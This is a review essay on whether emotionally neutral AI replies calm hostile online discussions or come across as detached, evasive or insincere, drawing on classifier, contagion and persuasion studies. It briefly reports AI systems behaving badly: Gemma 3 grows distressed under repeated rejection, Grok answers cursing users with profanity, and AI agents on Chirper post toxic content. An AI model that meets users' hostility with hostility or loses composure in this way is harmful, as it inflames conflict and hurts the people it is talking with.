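# Emotionally Neutral AI Replies in Hostile Online Discussions: Do They Calm People, and Why They Can Seem Detached or Insincere

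## What a neutral AI reply is, and where people meet one

An emotionally neutral AI reply is a language model's response to an angry or upset post, written in a tone that shows little or no feeling. People now meet such replies on social networks and in private chats. Researchers disagree about their effect. A neutral reply might calm an argument, or it might seem cold and insincere to the angry person. If most replies in a public debate sounded that way, the debate might lose some of the concern and moral conviction that belong in it.

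A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of existing writing, then on example answers and ratings of its own output, until it works as an assistant. Both stages plausibly push it toward a measured tone. Some developers filter the writing before the first stage. Google and DeepMind, for example, have reported removing text that toxicity-detection software flagged, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). In the second stage, raters tend to mark down answers that rant or insult. The calm tone is only a default, and most models will write a furious speech if asked.

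### Four properties that are easy to confuse

A reply can be neutral in emotion or in stance. Emotional neutrality means showing little or no feeling, and stance neutrality means not taking a side on the question in dispute. A reply can have either quality without the other. Politeness is separate from both and means being courteous in form, for example by giving thanks, softening requests and avoiding rudeness. Acknowledgement means showing an understanding of the other person's view or feeling without agreeing with it.

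Suppose a local news page posts about a flood, and someone comments: "Ten years they had to fix that wall. TEN YEARS. My mother's kitchen is under a metre of water and nobody picks up the phone." Here are five replies a language model could give.

| Reply | Emotionally neutral? | Stance-neutral? | Polite? | Acknowledges? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat and factual: "The council approved repairs to the wall in 2019. Work starts in March." | Yes | Yes | Barely: no rudeness, no courtesy | No |
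| Polite but evasive: "Thank you for sharing this. Flood defence is a complex issue with many perspectives." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Acknowledging the anger: "It sounds like you're furious about the ten-year wait, and worried about your mother's house." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calm but taking a side: "The council isn't to blame. No wall of that height would have held this much water." | Yes | No | Barely | No |
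| Telling the writer to calm down: "Please calm down. Getting angry won't help anyone." | Yes | Yes, about the wall | Only in form | No |

All five are emotionally neutral, so measuring only tone would not distinguish them, even though the flood victim would presumably react to them very differently.

The acknowledging reply counts as neutral in tone because it names a feeling without expressing one. "Oh no, that's awful, I'm so sorry" would not count. The reply telling the writer to calm down also mentions anger, but as a fault to correct, and nothing in it responds to what the writer said about the kitchen. The evasive reply is more polite, but it also leaves out the kitchen and would fit under any comment about a flood.

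Some researchers treat these properties separately. Jundi, Vecchi and colleagues (2025), in *It Is Not Only the Negative that Deserves Attention!*, studied replies meant to improve a discussion rather than police it. They collected 400 replies, 100 from professional moderators and 300 from a language model, and had five people judge each one. The judges rated whether the reply kept a neutral opinion on the topic, and separately whether it was welcoming, encouraging and acknowledging. A reply can do both. One sample in the paper opens with "Great point!" and asks a commenter how much social contact matters to their job satisfaction, which is warm and takes no side on remote work.

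That second rating combines acknowledgement with general friendliness, so it doesn't quite separate being understood from being flattered. The judges also agreed very little across the ratings, scoring 0.159 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The distinctions are clear enough in theory, but whether a particular reply has a particular property often depends on the reader.

The flood comment is angry but not hostile. Hostility means insults, threats, contempt or hate directed at people in the discussion, and the writer attacks nobody there. "Anyone here defending the council is a moron" would be hostile, even if its writer weren't angry. A reply might therefore reduce someone's anger without making them less hostile, or stop their insults while they stay just as angry.

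### How software scores tone

Studies of online arguments usually involve too many comments for people to read, so researchers use software for much of the judging. They rely heavily on toxicity scores and emotion classifiers, but neither measures exactly what the definitions above describe.

The best-known toxicity score comes from Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. A developer sends it a comment, and a model that Jigsaw trained on comments labelled by people returns a number between 0 and 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion, and lists further scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. Toxicity is broader than hate speech, which targets people for characteristics such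 as religion or ethnicity. It overlaps with hostility but is not the same, because swearing about the weather can raise the score even when the comment isn't hostile to anyone.

Sources disagree about what the score means. The service's documentation, as quoted in a question on the code-sharing site GitHub, gives the example of "You are an idiot" scoring 0.8 and explains that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading. They say that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real forum, and that the score measures neither how many people would object nor how bad the comment is. Researchers then choose a cut-off, such as 0.7, and often don't report it.

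Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions. When one team rescored a standard collection of test prompts with a later version, 49% fewer were labelled toxic. Retraining may therefore explain part of a difference in results between studies from different years.

Toxicity scores typically go wrong by rating harmless text as toxic because of a word it contains. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because it named an identity. The software also scores each text alone, without information about who is talking to whom. It therefore tends to flag counterspeech (replies meant to make the author of a hateful post, or the onlookers, reconsider), since those replies often resemble the attacks they answer. By the same logic, "Please calm down" would probably score close to zero, even though the flood victim found it condescending.

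Perspective's last day will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to rerun the older measurements to check them.

An emotion classifier sorts text by feeling instead of by rudeness. One widely available example is *Emotion English DistilRoBERTa-base*, which Jochen Hartmann adapted from the model DistilRoBERTa-base and which is hosted on the site Hugging Face. It scores English text on seven labels: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. The scores add up to 1. "I love this!" gets 0.977 for joy, and the other six labels share the remaining 0.023. Hartmann assembled nearly 20,000 labelled texts, trained the classifier on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. It chose the right label 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing.

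The seven scores add up to a fixed total, so a high score reflects the classifier's confidence and doesn't directly measure how strongly the text expresses an emotion. A mildly irritated comment with one unmistakable angry word could score higher for anger than a long, bitter one that never names the feeling. Researchers often treat the scores as emotional intensity anyway, as Fan and Xu did in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Discourse* (2025) when they compared climate posts with AI replies to them.

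A common mistake of these classifiers is to confuse a text's topic with its emotion. Wegge and Klinger (2023), in *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification*, give the example "I organized the service for my aunt's funeral." The writer may well be proud, but if most training texts about funerals were labelled "sadness", the classifier will lean toward sadness. To measure this effect, they trained classifiers without one topic and then tested them on it. On a collection of personal stories about emotional events, performance fell from 68 to 59 points out of 100. The average fall across five collections was only 4 points, so the size of the problem varies. Under a post about a flood, where every comment mentions water and ruined houses, a classifier could still label a reply that only lists river levels as fearful or sad.

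Another difficulty with disaster posts is that people express anger without angry words. For *Detecting Perceived Emotions in Hurricane Disasters* (Desai, Caragea and Li, 2020), people labelled 15,000 tweets from three hurricanes. In one tweet, the writer demanded that Puerto Rico be "the ONLY THING in American News". The labellers marked it as anger and annoyance, though no word in it is angry on its own. The study's best model was right 68% of the time when judging whether an emotion was present, compared with 50% for random guessing.

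The label "neutral" is especially doubtful because it can mean that the software missed an emotion. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) used 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a network where people tag each post with their own mood. They counted how often classifiers labelled a post "neutral" when its writer had reported a feeling. Most of the tools, including large language models, did this more often with men's posts than with women's. If the angry people in a thread are mostly men, software may make the thread look calmer than it is.

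Human emotion labels are also unreliable. *HUME* (2025), a comparison of people and models on sorting tasks, found an emotion dataset in which a text about someone who feels "very cheated", supporting the family while a partner plays video games, is labelled "joy". That may be a mistake, but Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) found widespread disagreement in *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*. They asked four people to relabel lines of dialogue and counted the original label as a fifth vote. At least four of the five votes matched in only 35% of cases, mostly on neutral lines. Language models did worst on lines with negations and exclamation marks, both common in angry comments, with error rates of around 45–50% in one dataset. The researchers argue that many of these "errors" are sentences with more than one reasonable reading. Emotion labels can therefore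 support an average over thousands of replies, but not a judgment about a single reply.

### How AI text enters a discussion

The most visible form is a bot that posts public replies without being asked. Platforms are making bots easier to set up. In September 2026, X (formerly Twitter) launched a rewards programme for bots built on its chatbot Grok. *X launches Grok Bot rewards program to showcase AI utility* (Hutchinson, 2026) places the programme in a wider trend toward bots that take on online roles for their users, which could in principle include replying to angry strangers all day.

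An assistant that users summon works differently because someone in the thread has asked for it, perhaps to settle a point against an opponent. In late 2026, this is the form that large platforms most clearly use. X users can call on Grok in public posts, and Meta has been testing the same arrangement with Meta AI on Threads, its rival to X. The public test covered five countries at the end of July, according to TuttoAndroid's *Meta AI sbarca nei DM di Threads* (2026). Сизов (2026) reported in *Користувачі Threads тепер можуть спілкуватися з Meta AI у своїх особистих повідомленнях* that users can mute the assistant or hide its replies under their own posts. The people most irritated by its calm replies can therefore stop seeing them.

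After a moderator or a program removes a comment, a language model can also write privately to the comment's author to explain the rule or ask what they meant. The author may be angrier because of the removal, but has no audience to perform for. In Meta's private AI chats, by contrast, the user starts the conversation and can share a post from a heated thread to ask about it. Fielding (2026), in *All Threads users can now DM Meta AI*, reported that in July 2026 the company began bringing Meta AI to private messages on Threads, after doing so on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

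Finally, a person can get help with the wording of their own comment. In an early version of this, Coral, a comment system for news sites, checked each draft with Perspective and warned the writer if the score passed a threshold. The writer could then reword the comment, and if the second draft still scored too high, it went to a human moderator. A language model can also supply the new wording, and anyone can use a chatbot to do this without the platform's involvement. Other people in the thread then see a measured comment under a human name and usually cannot tell that the tone came from a model.

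## The view that calm AI replies can steady a heated thread

Fan and Xu made the hopeful case directly. They had found that language models answered climate posts in a subdued tone, and they suggested that such models could work as digital "stabilizers" in online arguments. A platform could bring a model into a thread when tempers rise and have it add a balanced comment with little emotion in it. The proposal rests on a short chain of claims:

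1. A language model's reply to an angry post is usually calmer than a person's would be.
2. The tone of the comments people have just read affects the tone of the comment they write next.
3. A language model can answer every heated comment, at any hour, without wearing out or hitting back.
4. So calm AI replies, posted in enough places, could cool arguments that would otherwise escalate.

The argument is most plausible as a claim about other readers rather than the angriest person in the thread. Suppose someone under the flood post calls the council's defenders morons. A defender who answers may well insult them back, leaving the next reader with two insults to look at. If a model answers first, giving the date of the repairs and mentioning the ten-year wait, that reader will see a civil reply after the insult. The insulter may be as angry as before, but someone who hasn't commented yet might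 write something milder. Even a small effect could add up, because preventing a hostile comment also prevents the replies it would have drawn.

People can do this work too, but they get tired, need sleep and are hurt by insults. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) tested constant attention from a model with 221 students in nine discussion threads. In six of the threads, an AI agent could comment after every two human comments. In the threads without AI, 63% of participants received no reply, compared with 27% in those with generic agents and 21% in those where the agents had a persona (an age, a gender and a writing style). The students were sharing Thanksgiving memories, so there was no hostility to calm, but the agents did reply to people whom everyone else had ignored.

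*From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) also offers some evidence from real quarrels. It compared how people and language models mediate in flame wars, online arguments that have descended into insults. The models' messages used "you" less often and scored lower on rough measures of toxicity, so they probably sounded less accusing, though they were about as assertive per sentence. They also contained fewer questions and were much longer and harder to read, so someone in the middle of an argument might not finish them.

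### Are AI replies calmer than human ones?

Fan and Xu collected climate posts by keyword and took 200 tweets and 100 Reddit comments from each month, so that a single heatwave or summit couldn't dominate the sample. This gave them 12,200 tweets and 10,900 comments. They gave each post to five models from 2024: Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.3, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models received only the post, with no instructions, so the replies reflect their default tone. Hartmann's seven-label emotion classifier then scored the posts and the replies.

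Gemma answered 52% of the angry Reddit comments with a reply that the classifier labelled neutral, and the other models behaved similarly. On Twitter, Claude's replies leaned somewhat positive.

Gemma gave neutral replies to 52% of angry comments, but also to 57% of neutral comments, 60% of joyful ones and 68% of surprised ones. (Fan and Xu describe the last three figures as the shares that turned angry, which must be a slip, since they offer them as evidence of neutrality.) Gemma therefore wasn't meeting anger with extra calm, since it replied neutrally to most comments and slightly less often to angry ones.

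Another limitation is that Fan and Xu compared the models' replies with the posts the models were answering, not with people's replies to those posts. People who answer an angry comment may also be calmer than its author, so part of the gap could come from the difference between starting an argument and responding to one.

Fan and Xu then compared the classifier's scores for each emotion, but the results in their text and tables conflict. They write that human posts scored higher than the models' replies for fear on Twitter and for disgust on Reddit. But their tables show the comparisons with "greater than" and "less than" signs, and according to the key, all five models scored higher than the human posts in both cases.

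Perhaps the key is backwards. Reversing it would fix the results for fear and disgust, but it would also show the AI replies as angrier than the human posts, which is the opposite of what Fan and Xu concluded.

| Emotion score | Fan and Xu's prose | Tables, by the printed key | Tables, with the key reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | AI lower | AI lower on both platforms | AI higher on both platforms |
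| Disgust | AI lower on Reddit | AI higher on both platforms | AI lower on both platforms |
| Fear | AI lower on Twitter | AI higher on Twitter, no difference on Reddit | AI lower on Twitter, no difference on Reddit |
| Neutral | AI lower | AI lower on both platforms | AI higher on both platforms |

Neither reading of the tables matches the paper's text in every row. The neutral scores are also odd for a study whose main finding is that AI replies are mostly neutral. Fan and Xu may have compared only texts with the same label, which could explain the scores. In that case, the models could have written more neutral replies even though the classifier gave each one a lower confidence score. Their description of the test is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

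A companion paper, *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), used the same number of posts and four of the same models, leaving out GPT-4o. The models replied to each post and also continued it as if they were its author. The researchers again found a shift toward neutral, especially in the replies, but they also report that "the overall proportion of anger increased in all cases". Gemma, for instance, gave angry replies to 21% of the disgusted Reddit comments and 14% of the surprised ones.

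Their table comparing the models' output with human posts can't settle the matter. In the Reddit half, every model's replies score lower than the human posts on anger but higher on disgust. The Twitter half is almost certainly mislabelled, because it repeats the same seven rows of results under different emotion names. For example, the Reddit results for anger reappear as the Twitter results for disgust.

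The models could have written a larger share of angry texts and still had lower anger scores if more of their texts were mildly angry and fewer were furious. The classifier may also have mistaken acknowledgement for anger, since a reply such as "It sounds like you're furious about the ten-year wait" contains an angry word. I trust the two papers' finding that models often answer angry climate posts neutrally, but not their measurements of how intense the remaining emotion was.

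Fan and Xu studied only the first reply to each post and had no readers judge it. They acknowledge that they can't draw conclusions about what people would write next or how a discussion would develop, so the "stabilizing effect on conversational dynamics" in their abstract is a hypothesis. They also warn that readers might find constant neutrality insincere, and that it could suppress moral stance.

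Other research supports the basic claim about tone more firmly. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-5.2, a newer model than any of Fan and Xu's, add comments to 120 real Reddit discussions about entertainment, gaming, technology and relationships. Its comments were more positive and much less toxic than the 48,315 human comments in the same threads. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) tested models tuned to imitate social media users. Software could still distinguish their replies from human ones with 70–80% accuracy, and toxicity and emotional tone were among the best clues.

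Some evidence comes from Grok's replies in real arguments on X. In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million tweets from threads Grok joined between March and October 2025, many of them about wars, elections or vaccines. A toxicity classifier flagged only 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%), none for threats or attacks on identity. The true rate may be higher, since X could have removed the worst replies before the researchers collected them.

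Replies with low toxicity can still be warm. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026), language models mostly wrote emails that were both formal and empathetic, while people's emails varied more and were sometimes curt or annoyed. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), raters scored replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Replies by people with a background in psychology averaged 3.71 for empathy, while replies by three language models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. A model that answers a climate argument neutrally may therefore answer a plea for help warmly. The flood victim's comment is part argument and part plea, so it's hard to predict which tone a model would use.

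### Is the calm built into the models?

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, found that neutrality depends heavily on the model and on how its developers trained it. This conflicts with Fan and Xu's description of the models' neutrality as "inherent", which would mean that a platform could count on almost any model to stay calm in a thread.

Researchers gave nine models tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles and rejected every answer, sometimes neutrally and sometimes with lines like "WRONG! This is pathetic." Another language model scored each response for frustration from 0 to 10. In the eight-turn conversations, over 70% of runs with the largest Gemma 3 model reached at least 5, a level at which responses included "Why is my brain struggling?" Google's Gemini models also showed elevated distress. For every model from other developers, less than 1% of runs reached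 that level.

To find out where the difference came from, Soligo and colleagues compared three model families before and after their training as assistants. Before it, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo produced distressed text at broadly similar rates. The training raised the rate in Gemma and lowered it in the other two. The researchers couldn't see the details of Google's training of Gemma, so they don't know which part caused the increase.

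The researchers easily fixed the problem by training Gemma further on 280 pairs of responses to number puzzles, one frustrated and one calm, so that it came to favour the calm kind. Across all their tests, the share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3%. (A version of the study for the machine-learning conference ICLR, titled *Gemma Needs Therapy*, gives 24.7% and 0.6%.) Adding reassuring messages to the conversation worked less well, leaving 10.5% of responses in three-turn conversations with frustration scores of 5 or above. This suggests that developers can train a model to be calmer, but can also accidentally train it to be less calm.

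This helps explain why Fan and Xu found Gemma so composed. They used an older version, Gemma 2, and collected a single reply to each post. In the long conversations, Gemma 3's average frustration score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 by the eighth. When Soligo and colleagues started from ordinary user requests instead of puzzles, no model reached 5 before the third turn. A study of first replies would probably miss this kind of instability, which might appear when a bot replies many times in a hostile thread.

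Rejecting puzzle answers is very different from insulting someone in a political thread. Gemma also directed most of its distress at itself. In a separate set of open-ended tests, it had the highest scores for fear, depression and frustration, but not for anger. If users provoked a bot built on Gemma, it would probably apologize abjectly before it insulted them.

Other models sometimes respond in kind. Three annotators read Grok's flagged replies and found that users had often asked for a rude persona, or had sworn at Grok and received an answer in the same style. One user who cursed at it got a correct but profane explanation of muscle proteins. Such replies were very rare, but users are most likely to provoke them in hostile threads.

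Language models can also produce hostility when they interact with each other. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined a social network made up of AI agents called Chirpers. Their toxic posts contained more anger and disgust than their posts in general. As in earlier studies of people, most of the toxic posts came from many moderately toxic accounts rather than a few extreme ones. A platform that wants a bot to calm heated threads would therefore need to test the particular model, with its actual instructions, over long and unpleasant conversations.

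### Does tone spread from one comment to the next?

A calm bot can help only if people are affected by the tone of what they have just read. The best evidence that they are comes from *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017), which examined whether trolling comes from a few unpleasant people or from ordinary people in bad circumstances. Its broad definition of trolling included swearing, personal attacks and off-topic provocation.

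Researchers recruited 667 people online and gave them a quiz. Half got easy questions and were told they had done well, while the others got very hard ones and were told they had done badly, which put them in a worse mood. Everyone then read an article about the 2016 US Democratic primary and had to post at least one comment below it. Some people saw three troll posts already at the top of the comments, and others saw three civil ones. Two experts judged whether each comment was trolling without knowing which group it came from.

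When people were in a good mood and saw civil opening comments, 35% of their new posts were trolling. A bad mood or troll comments alone raised this to nearly half, and both together raised it to 68%. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups, the opening comments must have caused part of the difference.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in 16.5 million comments from CNN.com, treating readers' abuse flags as a sign of trolling. They looked at exchanges of at least five posts in which a newcomer wrote the fifth. That post had a 2% chance of being flagged if none of the first four had been, 7% if one had been, and 49% if all four had been. A single flagged post was more strongly associated with trolling in the fifth post when it was the fourth post than when it was the first.

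That last result is encouraging for the stabiliser argument, because a calm reply would put some distance between an insult and the next commenter, but it is only a correlation. A flagged post in fourth place may mean that the argument has just turned nasty, in which case an extra reply wouldn't necessarily help. In the experiment, Cheng and colleagues compared threads that began with troll posts to threads that began civilly. They didn't add a calm comment to a thread that was already hostile. A bot's reply leaves the earlier insults in place, so it could have a much smaller effect than a civil start.

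The civil comments in the experiment also took positions. One argued that people shouldn't vote for a woman just because she is a woman. So the result is evidence for civil disagreement at least as much as for neutrality. A reply also can't easily undo a bad mood that someone brings from elsewhere, and mood had a slightly larger effect in the experiment than the opening comments did.

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, tested whether emotion spreads online by changing what 689,003 Facebook users saw for a week in January 2012. For some users, the software hid some of their friends' posts that contained negative words, and for others it hid some that contained positive words. For control groups, it hid a similar number of posts at random.

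People who saw fewer negative posts used fewer negative words and slightly more positive ones. Hiding positive posts had the opposite effect. But the changes were tiny. Seeing fewer negative posts reduced people's use of negative words by about seven in every 10,000 words. The researchers argued that even this would matter on a network as large as Facebook. Users hadn't specifically agreed to take part, and the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the data collection may not have fully followed the principles of informed consent.

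The experiment is relevant to neutral replies because hiding emotional posts leaves a more neutral feed. People who saw less emotion, whether positive or negative, became less expressive over the following days, which the researchers called a withdrawal effect. A thread might therefore be calmer partly because people are saying less. However, the experiment involved friends' updates rather than an argument between strangers, and Facebook hid emotional posts instead of adding calm ones.

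Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, found the same kind of spread without changing anyone's feed. Rain affected the emotional content of people's Facebook posts, and also of posts by their friends in cities where it wasn't raining. The rain couldn't have affected those friends directly, so the most likely explanation is that they were influenced by what they read.

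In *Emotionally Toned Online Discussions Evoke Subjectively Experienced Emotional Responses*, Syrjämäki, Ilves and colleagues asked people how comments made them feel, which none of the studies above did. They invented three news stories, about abortion, immigration for work and the legalisation of cannabis, and wrote five comments for each story in negative, neutral and positive versions. The versions had similar factual content and differed mainly in tone. After each thread, participants rated how pleasant or unpleasant they had felt on a scale from −4 to +4.

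In the first experiment, with 36 people, neutral threads left readers feeling about one point better than negative ones. The second experiment showed no clear difference between the two, but the COVID-19 pandemic had cut the group to 23 people, too few to rule out a moderate effect. In both experiments, readers felt better after positive threads than after neutral ones. A third experiment, with 94 people, compared only negative and positive threads, and readers again felt better after the positive ones. The researchers didn't measure what people would have posted afterwards. But if comments calm people by changing how they feel, a warm reply looks like a better choice than a neutral one.

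Tone may also spread without changing feelings much. Syrjämäki and colleagues describe an experiment by Masullo Chen and Lu in which uncivil comments made readers more likely to reply uncivilly, even though these readers didn't report worse emotions than those who saw civil comments. Perhaps they were copying what seemed acceptable. Cheng and colleagues explain their own result similarly, suggesting that people may react badly to an article but hold back until comments show them that others feel the same way.

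This second explanation is less favourable to AI replies. A civil comment from a neighbour is evidence of how people behave in the thread, which helps readers work out what their neighbours will tolerate. Readers who know that a comment came from a bot could reasonably ignore it, because its civility may only reflect how someone configured the bot.

People may also pay Grok less attention in general. Migliarini and colleagues found that within the same conversation, Grok's posts received 37.5% fewer replies than people's. That could mean Grok settles some disputes, or that people scroll past it and respond to the next insult from a person. The researchers leave open whether such bots steady arguments or inflame them. Finding out requires field experiments that put AI replies into hostile threads and track what people write next.

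## The view that neutrality reads as detachment or insincerity

Fan and Xu feared that constant neutrality might seem detached, avoidant or insincere. They thought all three impressions were most likely where people expect empathy or a statement of values, and the flood victim probably wants both.

Detachment, evasion and insincerity are different accusations. A detached replier doesn't care, an evasive one has a view but won't give it, and an insincere one says things they don't mean. The flat reply about the council's 2019 decision could easily seem detached, but it's hard to call insincere because it expresses no feeling or goodwill. "Flood defence is a complex issue with many perspectives" sounds evasive. "Thank you for sharing this" sounds insincere to anyone who doubts that the replier is grateful.

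Most of the evidence for this view comes from research on how people judge each other. Applying it to AI requires assuming that people judge machines in similar ways, which is less certain for some of the accusations than for others.

### Text without a voice or a face

Someone who says "Work starts in March" aloud can sound apologetic, weary or smug, but someone reading it has to guess the tone. Byron (2008) argued in *Carrying too heavy a load?* that people often misread work emails as more negative or more neutral than the sender intended. According to Stanford CIS's (2007) summary of the argument, friendly messages seem neutral and neutral ones seem negative.

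Byron blamed the lack of facial expressions and body language, along with delayed feedback, according to Newswise's *A drawback of email miscommunication*. A speaker who sees a frown can rephrase at once, but the writer of an email may never learn that it gave offence. In Academy of Management's *You aren't as good at writing emails as you think you are*, Byron said that writers also hear their own tone in their heads as they type and forget that the reader can't. She warned that messages containing only the facts can seem terse to the point of rudeness, as the flat reply to the flood victim does.

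Byron's paper is a theoretical argument built on earlier research, so it gives no figure for how often this happens. It also concerns a gap between what a sender meant and what a reader understood. A language model may have no warmer intention for the reader to miss, although its developers may have wanted it to sound friendly. Syrjämäki and colleagues' first experiment also showed that readers don't always treat neutral text as hostile. Byron's argument therefore supports a mild charge of detachment, namely that the reply seems colder than anyone intended.

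### Hidden feelings and unresponsive partners

Stronger evidence for that charge comes from conversations in which one person hides her feelings, which psychologists call expressive suppression. *The Social Consequences of Expressive Suppression* (Butler, Egloff and colleagues, 2003) reports two studies of pairs of women who had never met. In the first, both women watched an upsetting film and then discussed it. Without telling her partner, the researchers asked one woman in each pair to hide her emotions, behave naturally, or think about the film in a way that made it less upsetting (reappraisal).

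Only hiding emotions disrupted the conversation, and the partners of women who hid theirs had larger rises in blood pressure than the other partners. In the second study, hiding emotions raised blood pressure in both women, reduced their rapport and made a friendship less likely. Impett et al. (2014) point out in *The costs of perceived partner suppression during relationship sacrifice* that the partners didn't report feeling more negative emotion themselves. A survey of their mood might have missed the problem.

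The women who reappraised the film had also reduced their emotional response, yet their partners' blood pressure rose no more than it did with women who behaved naturally. So calm alone doesn't seem to cause the problem. *Emotion regulation* (Gross, 2002), a review by one of the researchers, offers a likely explanation. People who suppress their feelings hide the pleasant ones too, and the effort of watching their own faces distracts them from the other person. Gross added that nobody yet knew which part of the suppressors' behaviour affected their partners. If it was their unresponsiveness, a calm AI reply could avoid the problem by responding to what the angry person wrote, as the acknowledging reply to the flood victim does.

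Bahl and Ouimet (2022), in *Smiling won't make you feel better*, tested faked warmth as well. They had 164 women get acquainted with a man the researchers had told to be aloof. Some of the women were told to keep a straight face, some to smile as much as possible and the rest to behave naturally. Coders who didn't know the purpose of the study watched videos of the conversations and rated the women on qualities such as friendliness. They rated the straight-faced women lower than those who behaved naturally, and the smiling women higher.

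The women had been told to smile, so the coders favorably rated warmth that was at least partly an act. This suggests that detachment may count against a speaker more than unnoticed insincerity does. Readers who know that a machine wrote "I'm so sorry" have an obvious reason to notice the insincerity, and experiments with AI labels can test whether they do. Adding warmth to make a bot seem less detached may therefore make it seem more insincere.

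*Emotion regulation and culture* (Butler, Lee and Gross, 2007) found that suppressing emotion made people less responsive and gave their partners a worse impression of them, but that this depended on the suppressors' cultural values. According to a textbook chapter, Penn State's *Emotion Regulation*, partners saw women with European values who hid their feelings as more hostile and withdrawn than women with bicultural values who did the same. Readers in an international thread could easily disagree about whether a flat reply is insulting or ordinary.

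All these experiments took place face to face, where a blank expression is strange and hard to ignore. No comment in a thread shows a face, so a flat reply probably stands out less there. The lesson about responsiveness seems more likely to apply online than the effect sizes do.

### Refusing to take a side

The evidence on evasion concerns stance neutrality. In *When and Why "Staying out of It" Backfires*, Silver and Shaw (2022) ran 11 experiments with 4,383 people to find out how observers judge someone who declines to give an opinion on a moral or political issue. They expected observers to reason roughly that a person who agreed with those around her could honestly say so with nothing to lose, so a person who declines probably disagrees and is hiding it.

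In one experiment, 301 people read about a judge, a businessman or an elected representative who called an issue complex and declined to take a side. They guessed the speaker's real opinion on a scale from −3 (strongly liberal) to +3 (strongly conservative). The speaker used the same words each time, but the average guess leaned conservative (+1.11) when the audience was liberal and liberal (−0.89) when the audience was conservative.

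Silver and Shaw also compared declining with open disagreement. Participants rated how sincere, trustworthy and honest the person was, and these ratings gave a trust score from 1 to 7. In each case below, the open disagreement was with the participant's own view.

| Person | Issue | Trust after declining | Trust after disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businessman considering a run for office | Kneeling during the national anthem | 3.25 | 5.01 |
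| Anonymous partner in a game for money | Gun ownership | 4.20 | 5.07 |
| One of two possible partners in the game | Gun ownership | 4.03 | 5.26 |
| New friend at a gathering | Gun control | 4.46 | 5.29 |
| Businesswoman running for office | Border security | 3.04 | 5.21 |

The game was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate and can gain at the other's expense by refusing. Participants cooperated with 90.1% of partners who agreed with them about guns, 72.7% of those who disagreed and 70.5% of those who declined to say. The last two figures are too close to tell apart, so the lower trust didn't make people cooperate less. It did affect whom they wanted to play with, as 61.2% chose a partner who disagreed with them over one who had declined to take a side.

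Giving a reason for neutrality helped somewhat. Trust in the new friend rose from 4.46 to 4.97 when he said there were good arguments on both sides, and to 5.04 when he said he didn't know enough, though the second reason also made him seem much less competent. Evidence that the neutrality was real helped most. Trust in the businesswoman rose from 3.04 to 5.02 when participants learned she had told her husband she had always been neutral on immigration, so people were objecting more to apparent concealment than to neutrality itself.

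This directly supports the charge of evasion. It also supports the charge of insincerity, because participants thought the speaker was presenting a false front and rated them as less sincere and honest. It provides little evidence about emotional tone. "The council isn't to blame" is as calm as "many perspectives", and Silver and Shaw's results suggest that the flood victim might trust the person who wrote it more, even if she disagreed.

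Newer research finds that neutral people can also seem detached. *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds* (Kelly, 2026) describes another 11 studies by Gabrielle Adams, Rachel Ruttan and Katherine DeCelles. In one, 605 people imagined asking the guests at a holiday dinner about a proposed safe drug injection site. They saw a neutral guest as more strategic and keener to avoid conflict than guests who took a side, but also as more apathetic. In another, a nationally representative sample rated people who wrote neutral social media posts as negatively as people who openly disagreed with them.

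Adams and her colleagues also found an exception. Participants judged someone who opted out of the conversation entirely to be about as moral as someone who shared their opinion, according to Rotman Insights Hub's *The hidden risk of staying neutral*. This partly conflicts with Silver and Shaw's study, in which a new friend still lost some trust when he explained that he tried not to talk politics with friends. But the studies used different measures, and a person can seem decent and still seem to be hiding something. For a bot, opting out would normally mean not posting, which is safer than entering an argument uninvited to say that there are many perspectives.

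### What calm implies about a complaint

A calm answer may also suggest that the complaint isn't worth getting upset about. Johnson and Connelly's study of feedback delivered through a computer drew on Van Kleef's theory of emotions as social information, which holds that people learn about a situation from the emotions others show. If a neighbour gets angry about the wall, the flood victim learns that someone else thinks the council has behaved badly. If the reply shows no anger or alarm, she may conclude that its author thinks ten years is a reasonable wait.

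A text can therefore be stance-neutral in its wording and still seem to favour one side. "Work starts in March" doesn't defend the council, but someone whose kitchen is under a metre of water may take it to mean that March is soon enough. She could accuse the replier of detachment, for not caring about her kitchen, or of evasion, for siding with the council without admitting it.

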